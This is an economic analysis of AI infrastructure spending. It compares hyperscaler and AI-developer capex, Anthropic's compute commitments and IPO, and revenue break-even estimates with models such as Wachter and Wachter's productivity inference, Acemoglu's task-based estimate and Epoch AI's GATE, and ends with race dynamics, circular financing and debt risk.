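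The full $100 is the right number for judging whether customers pay enough to support the equipment, because Amazon's commission helps pay for Amazon's servers. If counting this way would also raise OpenAI's third-quarter revenue by 40%, the two developers' sales come to about $31 billion for the quarter, or $124 billion a year. This is only a rough figure, because investors who tried to do the conversion properly decided they did not have enough information.

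Cloud revenue has another weakness as evidence of demand. When OpenAI spends investors' money on rented computing, the cloud company reports an ordinary sale, even though no user of AI has paid for it. The cloud company can cover its full user cost this way for as long as investors keep funding OpenAI. Anthropic needs investors' money less, though it too spends mostly on future products. In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

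Anthropic's two computing bills came to 74% of its revenue. If other AI developers spent the same share of revenue on computing, they would need about $710 billion a year from customers to cover $467 billion of user cost and $60 billion of running costs. This estimate is probably too high, because Meta and Google also use their equipment to improve advertising and search, and that income isn't counted as AI revenue. Applying the same method only to spending above the 2022 level gives about $490 billion a year.

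### Commitments and the public offering

By November 2026 Anthropic had committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. OpenAI has committed about $750 billion, according to *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026). Much of this money will become income for the hyperscalers, so adding it to their capex would be another form of double counting. In October, Anthropic's commitments included at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI division.

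These contracts make the hyperscalers' spending look safer, because Anthropic owes much of the money whether or not it uses the computing. They also move the risk to Anthropic, whose customers have promised much less. Kahn notes that many of these customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future services, roughly 1% of what Anthropic has since committed to spend. Competition adds to the risk. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue growth by about $600 million.

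About $70 billion of the commitments are due within 12 months, which is slightly more than a year of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. But the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and it was about to raise more.

In a filing on November 17, Anthropic proposed to sell shares at $70–78 each (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). The next day it set the price at $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The offering raised more than $81.3 billion, the largest initial amount in any stock market debut, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). The shares closed at just over $97 on their first day of trading (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

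Anthropic can therefore meet its commitments for the next year or two even if its growth disappoints. After that, it will need revenue from customers to meet them. For example, if it paid the remaining $825 billion evenly over ten years, it would owe more than $80 billion a year. That exceeds its annualized revenue of $68 billion in the third quarter, though at recent growth rates its revenue would surpass the annual payments within months.

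### How earlier break-even estimates have fared

In June 2024 David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, published *AI's $600B Question*, a widely repeated estimate of the revenue needed to repay AI spending. He started with Nvidia's expected sales of $150 billion a year, doubled them to include the rest of the data center, and doubled the result so that the companies using the chips could earn a 50% margin, which brought the total to $600 billion. Even on generous assumptions, he could find only about $100 billion of AI revenue, which left a gap of $500 billion.

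Cahn was right that revenue was far too low, and two years later the generative AI market was still only about a third of $600 billion. But the $600 billion is what one year's purchases must bring in over their whole life. Spread over four years, the 2024 chips needed about $150 billion a year, which the market has now passed. Companies have since bought several times as much equipment, so the shortfall is now in the revenue needed to repay the newer purchases. Predictions that spending would soon fall because of the gap were wrong, at least through 2026.

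The consulting firm Bain estimated in its *Technology Report 2025* that the industry would need $2 trillion of annual revenue by 2030 to pay for about $500 billion of capex a year, and expected it to fall $800 billion short. The five hyperscalers passed $500 billion of capex in 2026, four years early. The revenue forecast can't be checked yet, but revenue would have to grow about 78% a year from $200 billion to reach $2 trillion by late 2030. That is well below the growth of the past three years but very fast for an industry of this size. In Bain's estimate, capex is also about a quarter of revenue. At that ratio, 2026 capex would require $3 trillion of annual revenue, more than four times the $710 billion from the user cost method. A mature cloud business may well need that ratio, but it is a harsh test for an industry that is building capacity before it has the customers to use it.

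JPMorgan's analysts estimated in November 2025 that earning a 10% return on AI investment through 2030 would require about $650 billion of revenue a year, indefinitely. They compared this to an extra $35 a month from every iPhone user, which made it sound out of reach. Revenue would have to grow about 34% a year to rise from $200 billion to $650 billion by late 2030, and OpenAI and Anthropic each grew by more than that in a single quarter of 2026. The revenue target now looks much easier to reach, but the forecast may have assumed too little spending.

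All three estimates were useful measures of how much revenue the spending required but poor predictors of how soon it would arrive. Companies were willing to keep building even if the gap between required and actual revenue did not close quickly.

### A large industry or a transformed economy

Annual revenue of $700 billion would make AI one of the world's largest industries. It would equal about 2% of US GDP, or around 0.6% of world output. If AI revenue rose from $200 billion to $710 billion over two years, and every extra dollar were new American output, US growth would rise by about 0.75 percentage points a year, from 2% to about 2.75%. The effect on measured growth could be smaller, because much of the revenue will come from abroad or replace spending on other software and services. However, customers may also gain more from AI than they pay for it.

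That would mean two very good years, but growth would still be well short of 5%, and the boost would end when revenue stopped rising. The hyperscalers could therefore earn their 15% in an economy that grows much as it did before. They could also lose money in a transformed economy if competition drove the price of computing down to the cost of electricity.

The speed of revenue growth is better evidence for economic transformation than the amount of revenue needed to repay the spending. You and Bye calculate that if AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the current size of the world economy in about six years. Little more than one of those triplings would pay for the equipment installed by the end of 2026. You and Bye call the extrapolation very naive, and Anthropic's growth has already slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

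## Working back from spending to the growth it assumes

Wachter and Wachter reverse the repayment calculation, which tests whether revenue is high enough to justify the spending. They assume the spending is justified and work out how productive AI would have to be. They conclude that productivity in the AI sector must rise to about 2.7 times its earlier level, which would add roughly 5% to US GDP by 2030. They also describe scenarios in which AI adds 20% or 58%, but those depend on odds they assumed rather than inferred from the spending.

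### From capital spending to productivity

The argument starts from the same break-even rule as the repayment calculation. Firms buy equipment until the last dollar spent earns just enough to cover its user cost, which is 40 cents a year at a 15% return and 25% depreciation.

The other premise is that the best amount of equipment rises in proportion to productivity. Each extra server earns less than the one before. If productivity doubles, every server earns more, and firms add servers until the last one is back to earning 40 cents on the dollar. Wachter and Wachter use a standard formula for output, in which this happens exactly when the stock of equipment has doubled:

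output = productivity^(2/3) × capital^(1/3)

If the premises hold, growth in the stock shows how much productivity has grown. The size of the stock has to be estimated from spending figures. The five hyperscalers spent $155 billion in 2022 and about the same in 2023, which suggests that they were mostly replacing old equipment. If $155 billion replaced a quarter of the stock, the whole stock was worth $620 billion.

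Their capex for 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion, including a forecast for 2026 and an estimate for 2027. For simplicity, Wachter and Wachter treat the productivity gain as having happened before 2024, and assume that firms catch up with it in the first year. If productivity and the stock both grow by a factor of m, the money has to cover:

- $155 billion to replace worn-out equipment in the first year
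- $620 billion × (m − 1) to enlarge the stock
- 3 × 0.25 × $620 billion × m to replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years

Setting the sum equal to $2,452 billion and solving for m gives

m = (2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7

The stock grows from $620 billion to about $1,670 billion.

In this formula, "productivity" combines technology with the number of workers. A sector that simply hired 2.7 times as many people would need the same increase in equipment. If the workforce stayed the same, total factor productivity (output from a given amount of labor and equipment) would be 1.9 times as high, and the extra equipment would account for the rest of the growth in output.

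### Why GDP rises by only 5%

In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth, and the Economics* (2026), Jessica Wachter, who wrote the paper with her brother Jonathan, says people on X may have misunderstood the 2.7, which applies to AI capital, not the whole economy. In the model, the AI sector produced about 3.1% of GDP before the boom. Growing to 2.7 times that size adds 1.7 times 3.1%, or about 5% of GDP, and raises the sector's share to 8%.

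A more direct calculation also gives 5%. The firms end up with about $1.05 trillion of additional equipment, which has to earn 40% a year, or $420 billion. The model assumes that a third of a sector's income goes to equipment, so the sector's output has to rise by three times that $420 billion, or $1.26 trillion. That is about 5% of GDP in the model.

Calculated this way, the result doesn't depend on how much AI equipment the firms owned in 2022. This helps because nobody knows how much of their spending that year went to warehouses and ordinary cloud servers. If only half of that spending was for AI, and the other half continued unchanged, the productivity factor would be 4.4 instead of 2.7, but GDP would still rise by about 5%.

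The result depends on equipment receiving a third of the income. That share is a common assumption for a whole economy, but AI relies far more on equipment. Anthropic's computing bills alone came to 74% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. If equipment received two-thirds of the AI sector's income, the same spending would add only about 2.6% to GDP.

Even the full 5% would be an ordinary gain in productivity. Over seven years it comes to about 0.8 percentage points a year, which Jessica Wachter compares to the information technology boom of the 1990s. The extra growth would then stop unless productivity jumped again. The spending is therefore consistent with managers expecting AI to be a very good business while the economy grows at close to its usual rate.

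The model may understate the benefit to everyone else. It has no spillovers, so AI companies keep all the gains and other industries don't become more productive. The Capitol Forum quotes Jessica Wachter agreeing that this makes the GDP figure an underestimate. The underestimate could be large if innovators usually capture only a few percent of the benefits of a new technology, as Nordhaus estimated.

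### One or two further jumps

For the larger scenarios, Wachter and Wachter suppose that productivity could jump by another factor of 2.7 in 2029, and again in 2030. They give each jump a 50% chance.

| Further jumps | Their name for the scenario | Assumed probability | AI share of output | Addition to GDP by 2030 | Yearly capex afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Moderate | 25% | 8% | 5% | $441 billion |
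| One | Transformative | 50% | 19% | 20% | $1,186 billion |
| Two | Singularity | 25% | 39% | 58% | $3,192 billion |

The additions to GDP grow quickly because each jump multiplies a larger sector. With two more jumps, the AI sector produces about 20 times as much as it did in 2022.

One further jump would add about 2.6 percentage points a year to growth over the seven years. A country that had been growing at 2% a year would then come close to 5%, a reasonable lower bound for transformative growth. But growth would have to stay that high, which would take still more jumps.

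The probabilities in the table are assumptions. Jessica Wachter explains that the best way to model "nobody knows" is a coin flip, because 50% is the most uncertain probability. But not knowing whether something will happen doesn't make its probability 50%. The paper cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers who gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, and a 10% chance by 2027. Outperforming humans at every task is a more demanding event than a jump in one sector's productivity, but the survey still gives little support for even odds for 2029.

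The average addition to GDP across the scenarios depends heavily on the odds chosen for each jump. It is 26% with 50% odds and 8.5% with 10% odds. Spending from 2024 to 2027 would be the same in both cases, because firms in the model don't anticipate the possible jumps until 2028.

The last column of the table shows that if no further jump arrives, capex falls to $441 billion a year, about 40% of the 2027 estimate. Spending would drop this much even though the companies had been right to build, because they would only be replacing old equipment.

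Suppose instead that the companies expect to keep spending $1,090 billion every year. At 25% depreciation, that would maintain a stock of about $4.4 trillion, seven times the 2022 level. Productivity would also have to be seven times as high, which nearly matches the scenario with one further jump. The same purchases can therefore imply a 5% gain or one close to 20%, depending on whether the companies are spending temporarily to catch up or will keep spending at this rate.

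### The chance of jumps after 2030

Wachter and Wachter estimate the chance of later jumps from the stock market. In May 2026 the companies in the S&P 500 index paid dividends worth 1.06% of their share prices. Inflation-protected Treasury bonds yielded 2.7%, and they assume investors want another 5% for the risk of owning shares, for a total return of about 8%. Dividends supply about 1 percentage point of that, so the other 7 have to come from dividend growth. Each jump raises productivity by 169%, so a chance of about 4% a year of a jump produces average growth of 7%.

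This leaves out share buybacks. When a company buys back its own shares, fewer remain, so the dividend per share can rise even if the company isn't growing. Suppose buybacks, after subtracting new shares issued, are worth 1.5% of share prices. Shareholders then receive 2.56% in total, the required growth falls to 5.4%, and the yearly chance of a jump falls to 3.2%.

A larger problem is that the calculation treats AI as the source of all the dividend growth of every company in the index, including banks and supermarkets. Elsewhere in the paper, Wachter and Wachter assume that the economy normally grows by 2.5% a year. Subtracting that growth lowers the chance to 2.6%, and also including the buybacks lowers it to 1.7%. Each percentage point subtracted from the 8% return would lower the chance by another 0.6 percentage points.

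If there is no jump in 2029 or 2030 and a 4% chance of one in each later year, AI adds an average of about 30% to GDP by 2050. With a 2% chance, the average would be roughly 13%, and about two-thirds of the simulated futures would have no later jump, compared with 44% at the higher rate. The paper's prediction that growth will eventually average about 7% a year also depends on the 4% chance, and applies only once AI makes up nearly the whole economy. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that their estimate for the years after 2030 is less precise than the rest.

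### How far the result depends on the premises

The table below repeats the main calculation with one assumption changed at a time. It leaves out the possible jumps after 2030, which slightly raise the published figures.

| Assumption | Productivity factor | Addition to GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Published assumptions | 2.7 | 5.2% |
| Equipment lasts three years | 3.0 | 5.5% |
| Equipment lasts about seven years | 2.2 | 4.7% |
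| Capex in 2027 only matches 2026 | 2.4 | 4.3% |
| Only capex from 2024 to 2026 counts | 2.0 | 3.0% |
| Purchases count in the year they happen | 3.5 | 7.7% |
| Required return fell from 15% to 10% | 2.2 | 4.2% |
| Firms already expected an even chance of a second jump | 1.9 | 3.5% |

The 2.2 for a seven-year life comes from the paper's appendix, which uses a depreciation rate of 15%. Wachter and Wachter prefer to keep 2.7 even at that rate because, they argue, the factor represents a real change in productivity, which an accounting assumption should not alter. Their argument isn't convincing, because they inferred the 2.7 from a formula that includes the depreciation rate. With jumps of 2.2, the three scenarios add roughly 5%, 15% and 39% to GDP instead of 5%, 20% and 58%.

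The rough estimate for 2027 makes up 44% of the spending in the calculation, so the productivity factor could be too high. But Wachter and Wachter mention the timing of purchases as a reason to think their estimate is too low. The published formula allocates much of the spending to replacing equipment as if firms had bought it in 2024, when they bought most of it later. More of the money therefore went into enlarging the stock, which implies a larger gain in productivity.

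The last row of the table matters most for inferring firms' beliefs from their spending. Even a possible jump in productivity makes equipment more valuable, because a firm that already owns chips would profit from the jump immediately. If firms were already acting on an even chance of a second jump, the first needed to be only a factor of 1.9. In an extreme case, productivity has not risen at all, and firms are betting on an even chance that it will jump by a factor of 4.9 within a year. Spending would be the same in each case, so we can't tell from it whether managers are certain of a moderate gain or gambling on a much bigger one.

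The break-even premise is also questionable, because companies racing for the same market may together build more than it can support, while a company protecting a monopoly would build less. To see how much a race could matter, Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each firm as if it expected to be the only survivor. The productivity factor was 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle.

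Wachter and Wachter conclude that the implied gain is large even for individual firms. But the ranking of firms mostly reflects how much each was spending at the start. Amazon's 2022 capital spending included a lot of warehouses, which makes its later growth look smaller, while Oracle spent only $5 billion that year. Correcting the error in Oracle's 2027 estimate also lowers its factor to about 5.4. More importantly, five companies can each have a consistent plan for winning a market that only two of them will win. Wachter and Wachter accept that if some firms fail, less equipment will remain in use and GDP will grow less.

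They also acknowledge the method's main limit, which is that it "identifies the productivity boom that managers believe has occurred" and cannot show that the boom has occurred. Managers can be wrong, as telecommunications companies were about the demand for fiber-optic cable. On the call, an audience member pointed out that the paper assumes investment is rational. Jessica Wachter agreed, and said that if companies were investing without thinking about the future, "that would be a problem for our story". She defended the assumption by saying that the largest American companies have mostly allocated capital well over the past 20 years.

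She also said the 2.7-fold gain should arrive by roughly 2030, though elsewhere in the conversation she allowed that it might take until 2034. If it never arrives, the buildout will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history", according to the paper.

### Acemoglu's much lower estimate

Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity by about 0.7% over ten years. He started from tasks instead of spending. Estimates of this kind multiply the share of the economy's tasks that AI will take over by the average cost saving. For example, saving 14% of the cost of 5% of all tasks raises productivity by 0.7%.

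Even Wachter and Wachter's 5% is much larger than task-based estimates, though the gap is smaller than the order of magnitude they describe. Their figure is for GDP, which includes the output of the additional equipment, while Acemoglu's 0.7% is for productivity alone. In their model, productivity by itself adds about 2.9% to GDP, roughly four times his estimate. Potlogea and Ho put Acemoglu's forecast for GDP as a whole at less than 2%.

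*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) traces the wide range of growth estimates to different assumptions about how many tasks AI can do, how much those tasks depend on other work, how fast firms adopt AI and reorganize around it, and whether it speeds up innovation. The effect on innovation could matter most, but adding up savings on existing tasks leaves out new products and faster research.

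National statistics can't yet show whether Acemoglu was right, because his estimate works out to 0.07 percentage points a year, far too small to distinguish from the effects of other causes of productivity growth.

Revenue offers a rough check on Acemoglu's forecast of a 0.7% gain after ten years, which would be worth about $230 billion a year in the United States. Customers spend roughly $200 billion a year on generative AI. If Americans accounted for half of that and saved $2 for every dollar they paid, they would already be about $100 billion a year better off, nearly half of what he forecast. If revenue tripled again and customers kept saving at that rate, the gain would exceed his forecast. This does not refute him, because nobody has measured how much customers save and some are only experimenting, but it suggests that the gain could pass his forecast well before the ten years are up.

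### What believers in full automation would spend

Wachter and Wachter ask what growth would justify the spending. The opposite question is how much people would spend if they expected AI to take over nearly all work.

Epoch AI's technical paper *GATE* (2025) models a feedback loop between AI investment and economic output. Investment pays for chips and research, which increase "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. More effective compute lets AI do more of the economy's tasks, which raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips. In the model, an imaginary planner for the whole world decides how much to invest to make people as well off as possible over time.

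With the default settings, the planner in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) immediately invests 20% of world output in AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year, according to the model's announcement. Potlogea and Ho, who worked on the model, later put the ideal investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. The five hyperscalers spent $381 billion that year, less than a sixtieth of that ideal. Their 2026 capex of around $800 billion is about a thirtieth of it.

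The figure is so large mainly because employers worldwide pay workers about $50 trillion a year. If AI could eventually do all of that work, reaching that point a year sooner could be worth tens of trillions of dollars, so the planner gives up a lot of consumption to speed up AI development.

Potlogea and Ho tried to bring the ideal investment closer to actual investment. They first assumed that AI developers receive only part of the benefit of their research, which barely changed the figure for 2025. They then added uncertainty, with a 50% chance that AI could never do more than 30% of tasks. That lowered the ideal investment from 24% to around 15% of world output. They suggest other explanations for the remaining gap, including the difficulty of automating physical work and fear of future regulation or taxes, but say it isn't clear which matters most. They conclude that the results are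 at least some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

It is hard to put much weight on that conclusion. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, Benzell and Fradkin criticize the curve that converts computing power into automated tasks, because nobody knows its shape and the results are sensitive to it. They also found no way to make the model produce ordinary growth, so it can't be used to estimate how likely ordinary growth is. When Benzell chose the most pessimistic setting available for the computing power that full automation requires, the model's world economy was still growing by 10% a year in 2030.

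The default settings also imply world growth of 23% in 2027. Benzell and Fradkin, both economists, put the chance of that at about one in a thousand, and Potlogea and Ho themselves call it extremely unlikely. Epoch AI recommends reading the results as a description of how the parts of the economy interact, not as precise predictions.

Another weakness is that the planner receives all the benefits of automation, whereas a company receives only what customers pay it. Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, considered a planner a reasonable starting point but wanted to see how taxes, subsidies and other distortions would change its choices. He also criticized the model for fixing how much humans and AI depend on each other, since that relationship will probably change as AI improves. Zvi Mowshowitz worries in *On Not Feeling the AGI* that the model ignores regulatory, legal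 and social obstacles.

Other critics think the model is too cautious. Ryan Greenblatt, another reviewer, argues that its assumptions effectively rule out AI that is much faster or better than people. The model's most aggressive preset was slower than the case he considers typical. Criticism from both sides doesn't show that the truth lies in between, though Potlogea and Ho take some comfort from it. The model was wrong by a factor of about 60 on the level of investment, the one result that anyone could check immediately.

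*AI worsens climate change*, which adds an AI sector to a well-known climate-economy model, gives much lower ideal levels. If AI affects growth about as much as earlier computing did, the ideal share of output to invest in AI by 2100 is 3.3–3.7%, depending on climate policy. If AI resembles a new industrial revolution, and growth per person reaches about 4% a year, the ideal share is 5.1–12.7%. The hyperscalers' 2026 capex is around 0.7% of world output. That figure covers only five firms, but even a planner who expected AI to affect growth only as much as earlier computing did would eventually invest much more.

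Wachter and Wachter provide a way to check the answer without a planner. They interpret Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as 300 million additional workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion in all. To reach that, the AI sector would have to produce about 22 times as much as it does after the first jump. If its equipment grew in proportion, the stock would be worth around $37 trillion, and replacing a quarter of it each year would cost about $9 trillion. Companies in 2026 were spending less than a tenth of that annual cost.

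So companies are not spending as though they were sure AI would soon do most work. Mowshowitz quotes Ethan Mollick, who studies AI in business, as saying that venture capitalists, judging by almost every investment they make, either don't believe in human-level AI or can't imagine what it would mean.

Low spending is only weak evidence that managers doubt full automation is coming. Even a manager who was certain of it could not spend $9 trillion a year without persuading lenders and shareholders to provide the money. Chip factories also take years to build. The shortfall is better evidence of what investors as a whole are willing to fund than of what the people running AI companies expect.

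The expected date of automation matters too. In GATE, spending on chips and research causes automation, so waiting delays the benefits. In Wachter and Wachter's model, productivity jumps for reasons unrelated to spending, and firms do best to buy equipment only when a jump has arrived or is close. If this model is closer to the truth, a company could be convinced that AI will do nearly all work by 2040 and still have no reason to buy the chips for it in 2026, because chips lose a quarter of their value each year.

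## Why spending can overstate or understate what investors expect

Wachter and Wachter infer expected growth from AI spending by assuming that companies spend only what they expect to earn back. But investors also put money into outcomes they consider unlikely, spend because a rival is spending, or leave part of the possible loss to someone else. In these cases, their spending overstates their confidence. It can also understate their confidence if shortages keep them from spending more or if they expect most of the benefits to go to other people.

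In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review ways of predicting artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They call investment by large technology companies "an implicit forecast" and argue that its size sets it apart from earlier bursts of enthusiasm. The most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom, a knowledge base called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade, while the big companies now spend more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure. Comparing one project with a whole industry exaggerates the difference, though the current boom is clearly far larger.

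The review also gives reasons for caution. The companies that invest the most are often the ones that predict AGI the soonest, so their budgets don't independently confirm their forecasts. Anthropic, for example, has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. If investors fund the company because they believe that prediction, their money adds little evidence for it, except to the extent that they checked it themselves. Companies may also invest because they fear a rival will reach AGI first, or because few other investments look as good. The lack of alternatives is the weakest of these explanations, because a company can return the money to its shareholders instead.

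### Long shots

Suppose a venture fund puts $10 million into a start-up that has a 5% chance of returning 50 times the money and otherwise returns nothing. The average payoff is $25 million, a return of about 16.5% a year if it takes six years, so the fund is right to invest even though it thinks the company will probably fail.

If the fund backs 20 such companies, there is a 36% chance that all of them fail. With 60 companies, the chance falls to 5%. These figures assume that the companies succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful for AI start-ups that depend on the same technology.

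A fund's investment in an AI company shows only that the fund considers success likely enough to justify the price. A fund that wants to earn 15% a year needs an average return of 2.3 times its money after six years. If success returns 50 times the investment and failure returns nothing, a 4.6% chance of success is enough.

Thinking Machines Lab's $2 billion seed round could be a bet of this kind. The round valued the company at $12 billion, according to Stanford HAI, so its investors would make 50 times their money if the company became worth $600 billion without issuing more shares.

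Investors in the largest rounds need a higher chance of success because the price has less room to rise. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion after its May 2026 round (Fortune, 2026), and a 50-fold rise would take it to $48 trillion, well above the annual output of the United States. An investor who needed an expected return of 2.3 times the money and thought success would triple the price had to consider success at least 77% likely. PitchBook (2026) calculates that the price required $345–450 billion of revenue in 2030, with 40–50% left after the direct costs of serving customers. If less than 35% remained, a fair price would be 70–81% lower.

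An investor could have bought shares in Anthropic as a long shot, but only if they saw some chance of it becoming worth tens of trillions of dollars. That is close to betting on a transformed economy. Deals above $1 billion make up almost half of AI venture capital by value, so long-shot investing explains most deals by number but a much smaller share of the money.

### Races

In 1980 the economists Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz analyzed research races in which the first firm to succeed takes the market. Firms in such a race can together spend more than is efficient, because each gains by taking business from rivals, but society gains nothing from the transfer.

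Competition can raise spending even when nobody thinks the market is worth any more. Suppose a market will bring its winner $100 billion of profit, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If two firms compete, each does best by spending $25 billion, for a total of $50 billion. If five compete, each spends $16 billion, for a total of $80 billion, which is 60% more.

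The firms in this example never spend more than $100 billion between them, so a race can increase spending on a market that firms believe is valuable, but it can't replace that belief. However, a company may be racing to protect profits it already earns. A company with a large search business might spend heavily on AI to keep its advertisers, even if it expects AI only to move advertising from one firm to another. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) describes the cloud companies' capital spending as partly defensive, because business customers could take their work elsewhere. It adds that defensive spending can still destroy value. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told analysts in July 2024 that investing too little was a much greater risk for the company than investing too much.

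*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), estimates how much this kind of competition adds to investment. It uses data from company accounts and disclosed deals to model firms competing for a few dominant positions. In the model, firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount, and about three times where demand responds less to price. The GDP gain that Wachter and Wachter infer would fall from about 5% to about 3% if the five hyperscalers' capex for 2024–2027 were divided by 1.5, and to about half a percent if it were divided by three.

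This correction is rough because the BIS model compares spending with what would be best for society, whereas Wachter and Wachter's method depends on what companies expect to earn. The BIS model also assumes that a few winners take most of the market. That may prove right for AI, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google have shared the cloud market for years.

In a more extreme result, *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (2026) finds that if rewards rise steeply with the quality of a firm's AI model, firms invest as much as they can afford and most lose money. Cheaper loans would then raise spending even if expectations stayed the same. But the largest hyperscalers still had a lot of cash left over in 2025, so for most of the boom they were not spending everything they could.

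### Suppliers that fund their customers

The CFA Institute describes deals that critics call circular, in which chip makers and cloud companies buy shares in AI firms or lend them money, and those firms commit to buying chips and computing for several years.

The best-known example is a September 2025 letter of intent in which Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. In return, OpenAI committed to filling new data centers with millions of Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (Smith, 2025). The plan covered 10 gigawatts of computing. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, the racks alone would cost about $234 billion, so the full $100 billion would have paid for a little over 40% of them.

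The table follows $10 billion through such a deal, assuming that OpenAI rents the chips from a cloud company.

| Transaction | Where the $10 billion appears |
|---|---|
| Nvidia buys new OpenAI shares | Venture funding |
| OpenAI pays the cloud company for computing | Cloud revenue |
| The cloud company buys chips from Nvidia | Capex and Nvidia's revenue |

The same $10 billion appears in four statistics, although it bought only one set of chips and no AI user has spent anything yet.

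The deal can also make Nvidia look more confident in OpenAI than it is. Suppose Nvidia pays $10 billion for OpenAI shares, and OpenAI spends the money on chips that cost Nvidia $3 billion to make. Nvidia has spent only $3 billion on net, so it would break even if the shares were worth 30% of what it paid. But this discount exists only if Nvidia could not have sold the chips to anyone else. When other buyers are waiting to pay cash, supplying OpenAI means giving up $10 billion from them. The chip shortage has therefore made Nvidia's investments better evidence of its beliefs than they would be if chips were plentiful.

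The $100 billion plan never became a contract. In February 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it was "never a commitment", according to The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026). By July the two companies had a different arrangement: Nvidia would reportedly guarantee $250 billion so that OpenAI could lease a data center. A guarantee adds nothing to venture funding or to Nvidia's capex, but whoever builds the data center will report the construction as capex. The lenders financing that construction are relying on Nvidia's ability to pay, so we can infer little about OpenAI from their willingness to lend.

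*Nvidia's $750bn AI deals push its credit default swaps to record* (Stan, 2026) reports that the yearly cost of insuring Nvidia's debt reached a record 0.82% of the amount insured after the company's $750 billion of AI deals. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the criticism of circular financing "ridiculous".

Totals for circular deals are unreliable because they mix promises of very different strength. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) lists OpenAI's $300 billion agreement with Oracle as a reported contract, and Nvidia's $100 billion as a letter of intent that stalled. Adding the OpenAI contract to Oracle's $523 billion backlog would also count it twice, because the backlog covers OpenAI as well as other customers.

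Anthropic has similar ties to Amazon and Google. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) notes that investors who also supply computing may profit from selling it as well as from their shares. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that training models never technically had to cost so much, and that the high cost kept this arrangement going by justifying ever higher valuations. That is hard to reconcile with the premium Anthropic pays for short-term computing, since a company that pays extra to get more computing quickly probably needs it.

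Carmakers also lend to the people who buy their cars, which isn't a problem as long as the buyers can repay. Similarly, circular deals are a problem only if AI developers fail to find enough paying customers. Revenue is rising fast at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a large and growing part of the money now comes from outside these deals.

### Debt and who bears the losses

Suppose a data center costs $100 and has equal chances of being worth $160 or $30. Its average value is $95, so an owner using only its own money would not build it. Now suppose the owner borrows $80 and will owe $88. If the project goes well, the owner keeps $72. If it goes badly, the owner gives the data center to the lender and loses only the $20 it put in. On average the owner gets back $36 for its $20, so it builds the data center.

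The lender gets back an average of $59 on its $80 loan. A careful lender would have demanded a repayment of $130, and the owner would then have dropped the project. So debt leads to overspending mainly when lenders underestimate the risk.

Aldasoro and colleagues found that private credit funds charged AI-related firms only 0.1 percentage points more interest, on average, than other borrowers. These funds, which lend to companies without going through a bank, had more than $200 billion of loans outstanding to AI-related firms in early 2026. The loans may be no riskier than average, since many of the firms classified as AI-related are ordinary cloud and data companies. But lenders may be underestimating the risk, in which case some owners are building data centers they would never have paid for with their own money.

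Borrowing has grown quickly since then. Companies issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing in 2026 through October, up from $130 billion in all of 2023, according to Yicai's summary of a Federal Reserve report. Such debt is now about 31% of the bonds issued by financially strong companies outside finance. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) puts the recorded debt of seven technology companies above $800 billion. Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026) reports that the companies also have $3 trillion of leases, contracts and guarantees that they do not record as debt.

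Meta's data center in Louisiana shows how such an obligation arises. Meta sold 80% of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl for $2.5 billion, according to Markus' Academy's *Data Centers*, a summary of a talk by Van Nieuwerburgh. A company set up for the project then borrowed $27.3 billion, so debt supplied about 90% of the money. Meta signed five four-year leases instead of one 20-year lease, and it can decline to renew them.

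Meta keeps much of the risk that this arrangement appears to leave with lenders, because it has guaranteed the owners a minimum value for the building if it moves out. Accounting rules let Meta avoid recording the later leases or the guarantee as liabilities. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that Meta could have borrowed the money itself at an interest rate 1.2 percentage points lower. The difference is about $330 million a year, which Meta seems to be paying mainly to keep the debt out of its accounts.

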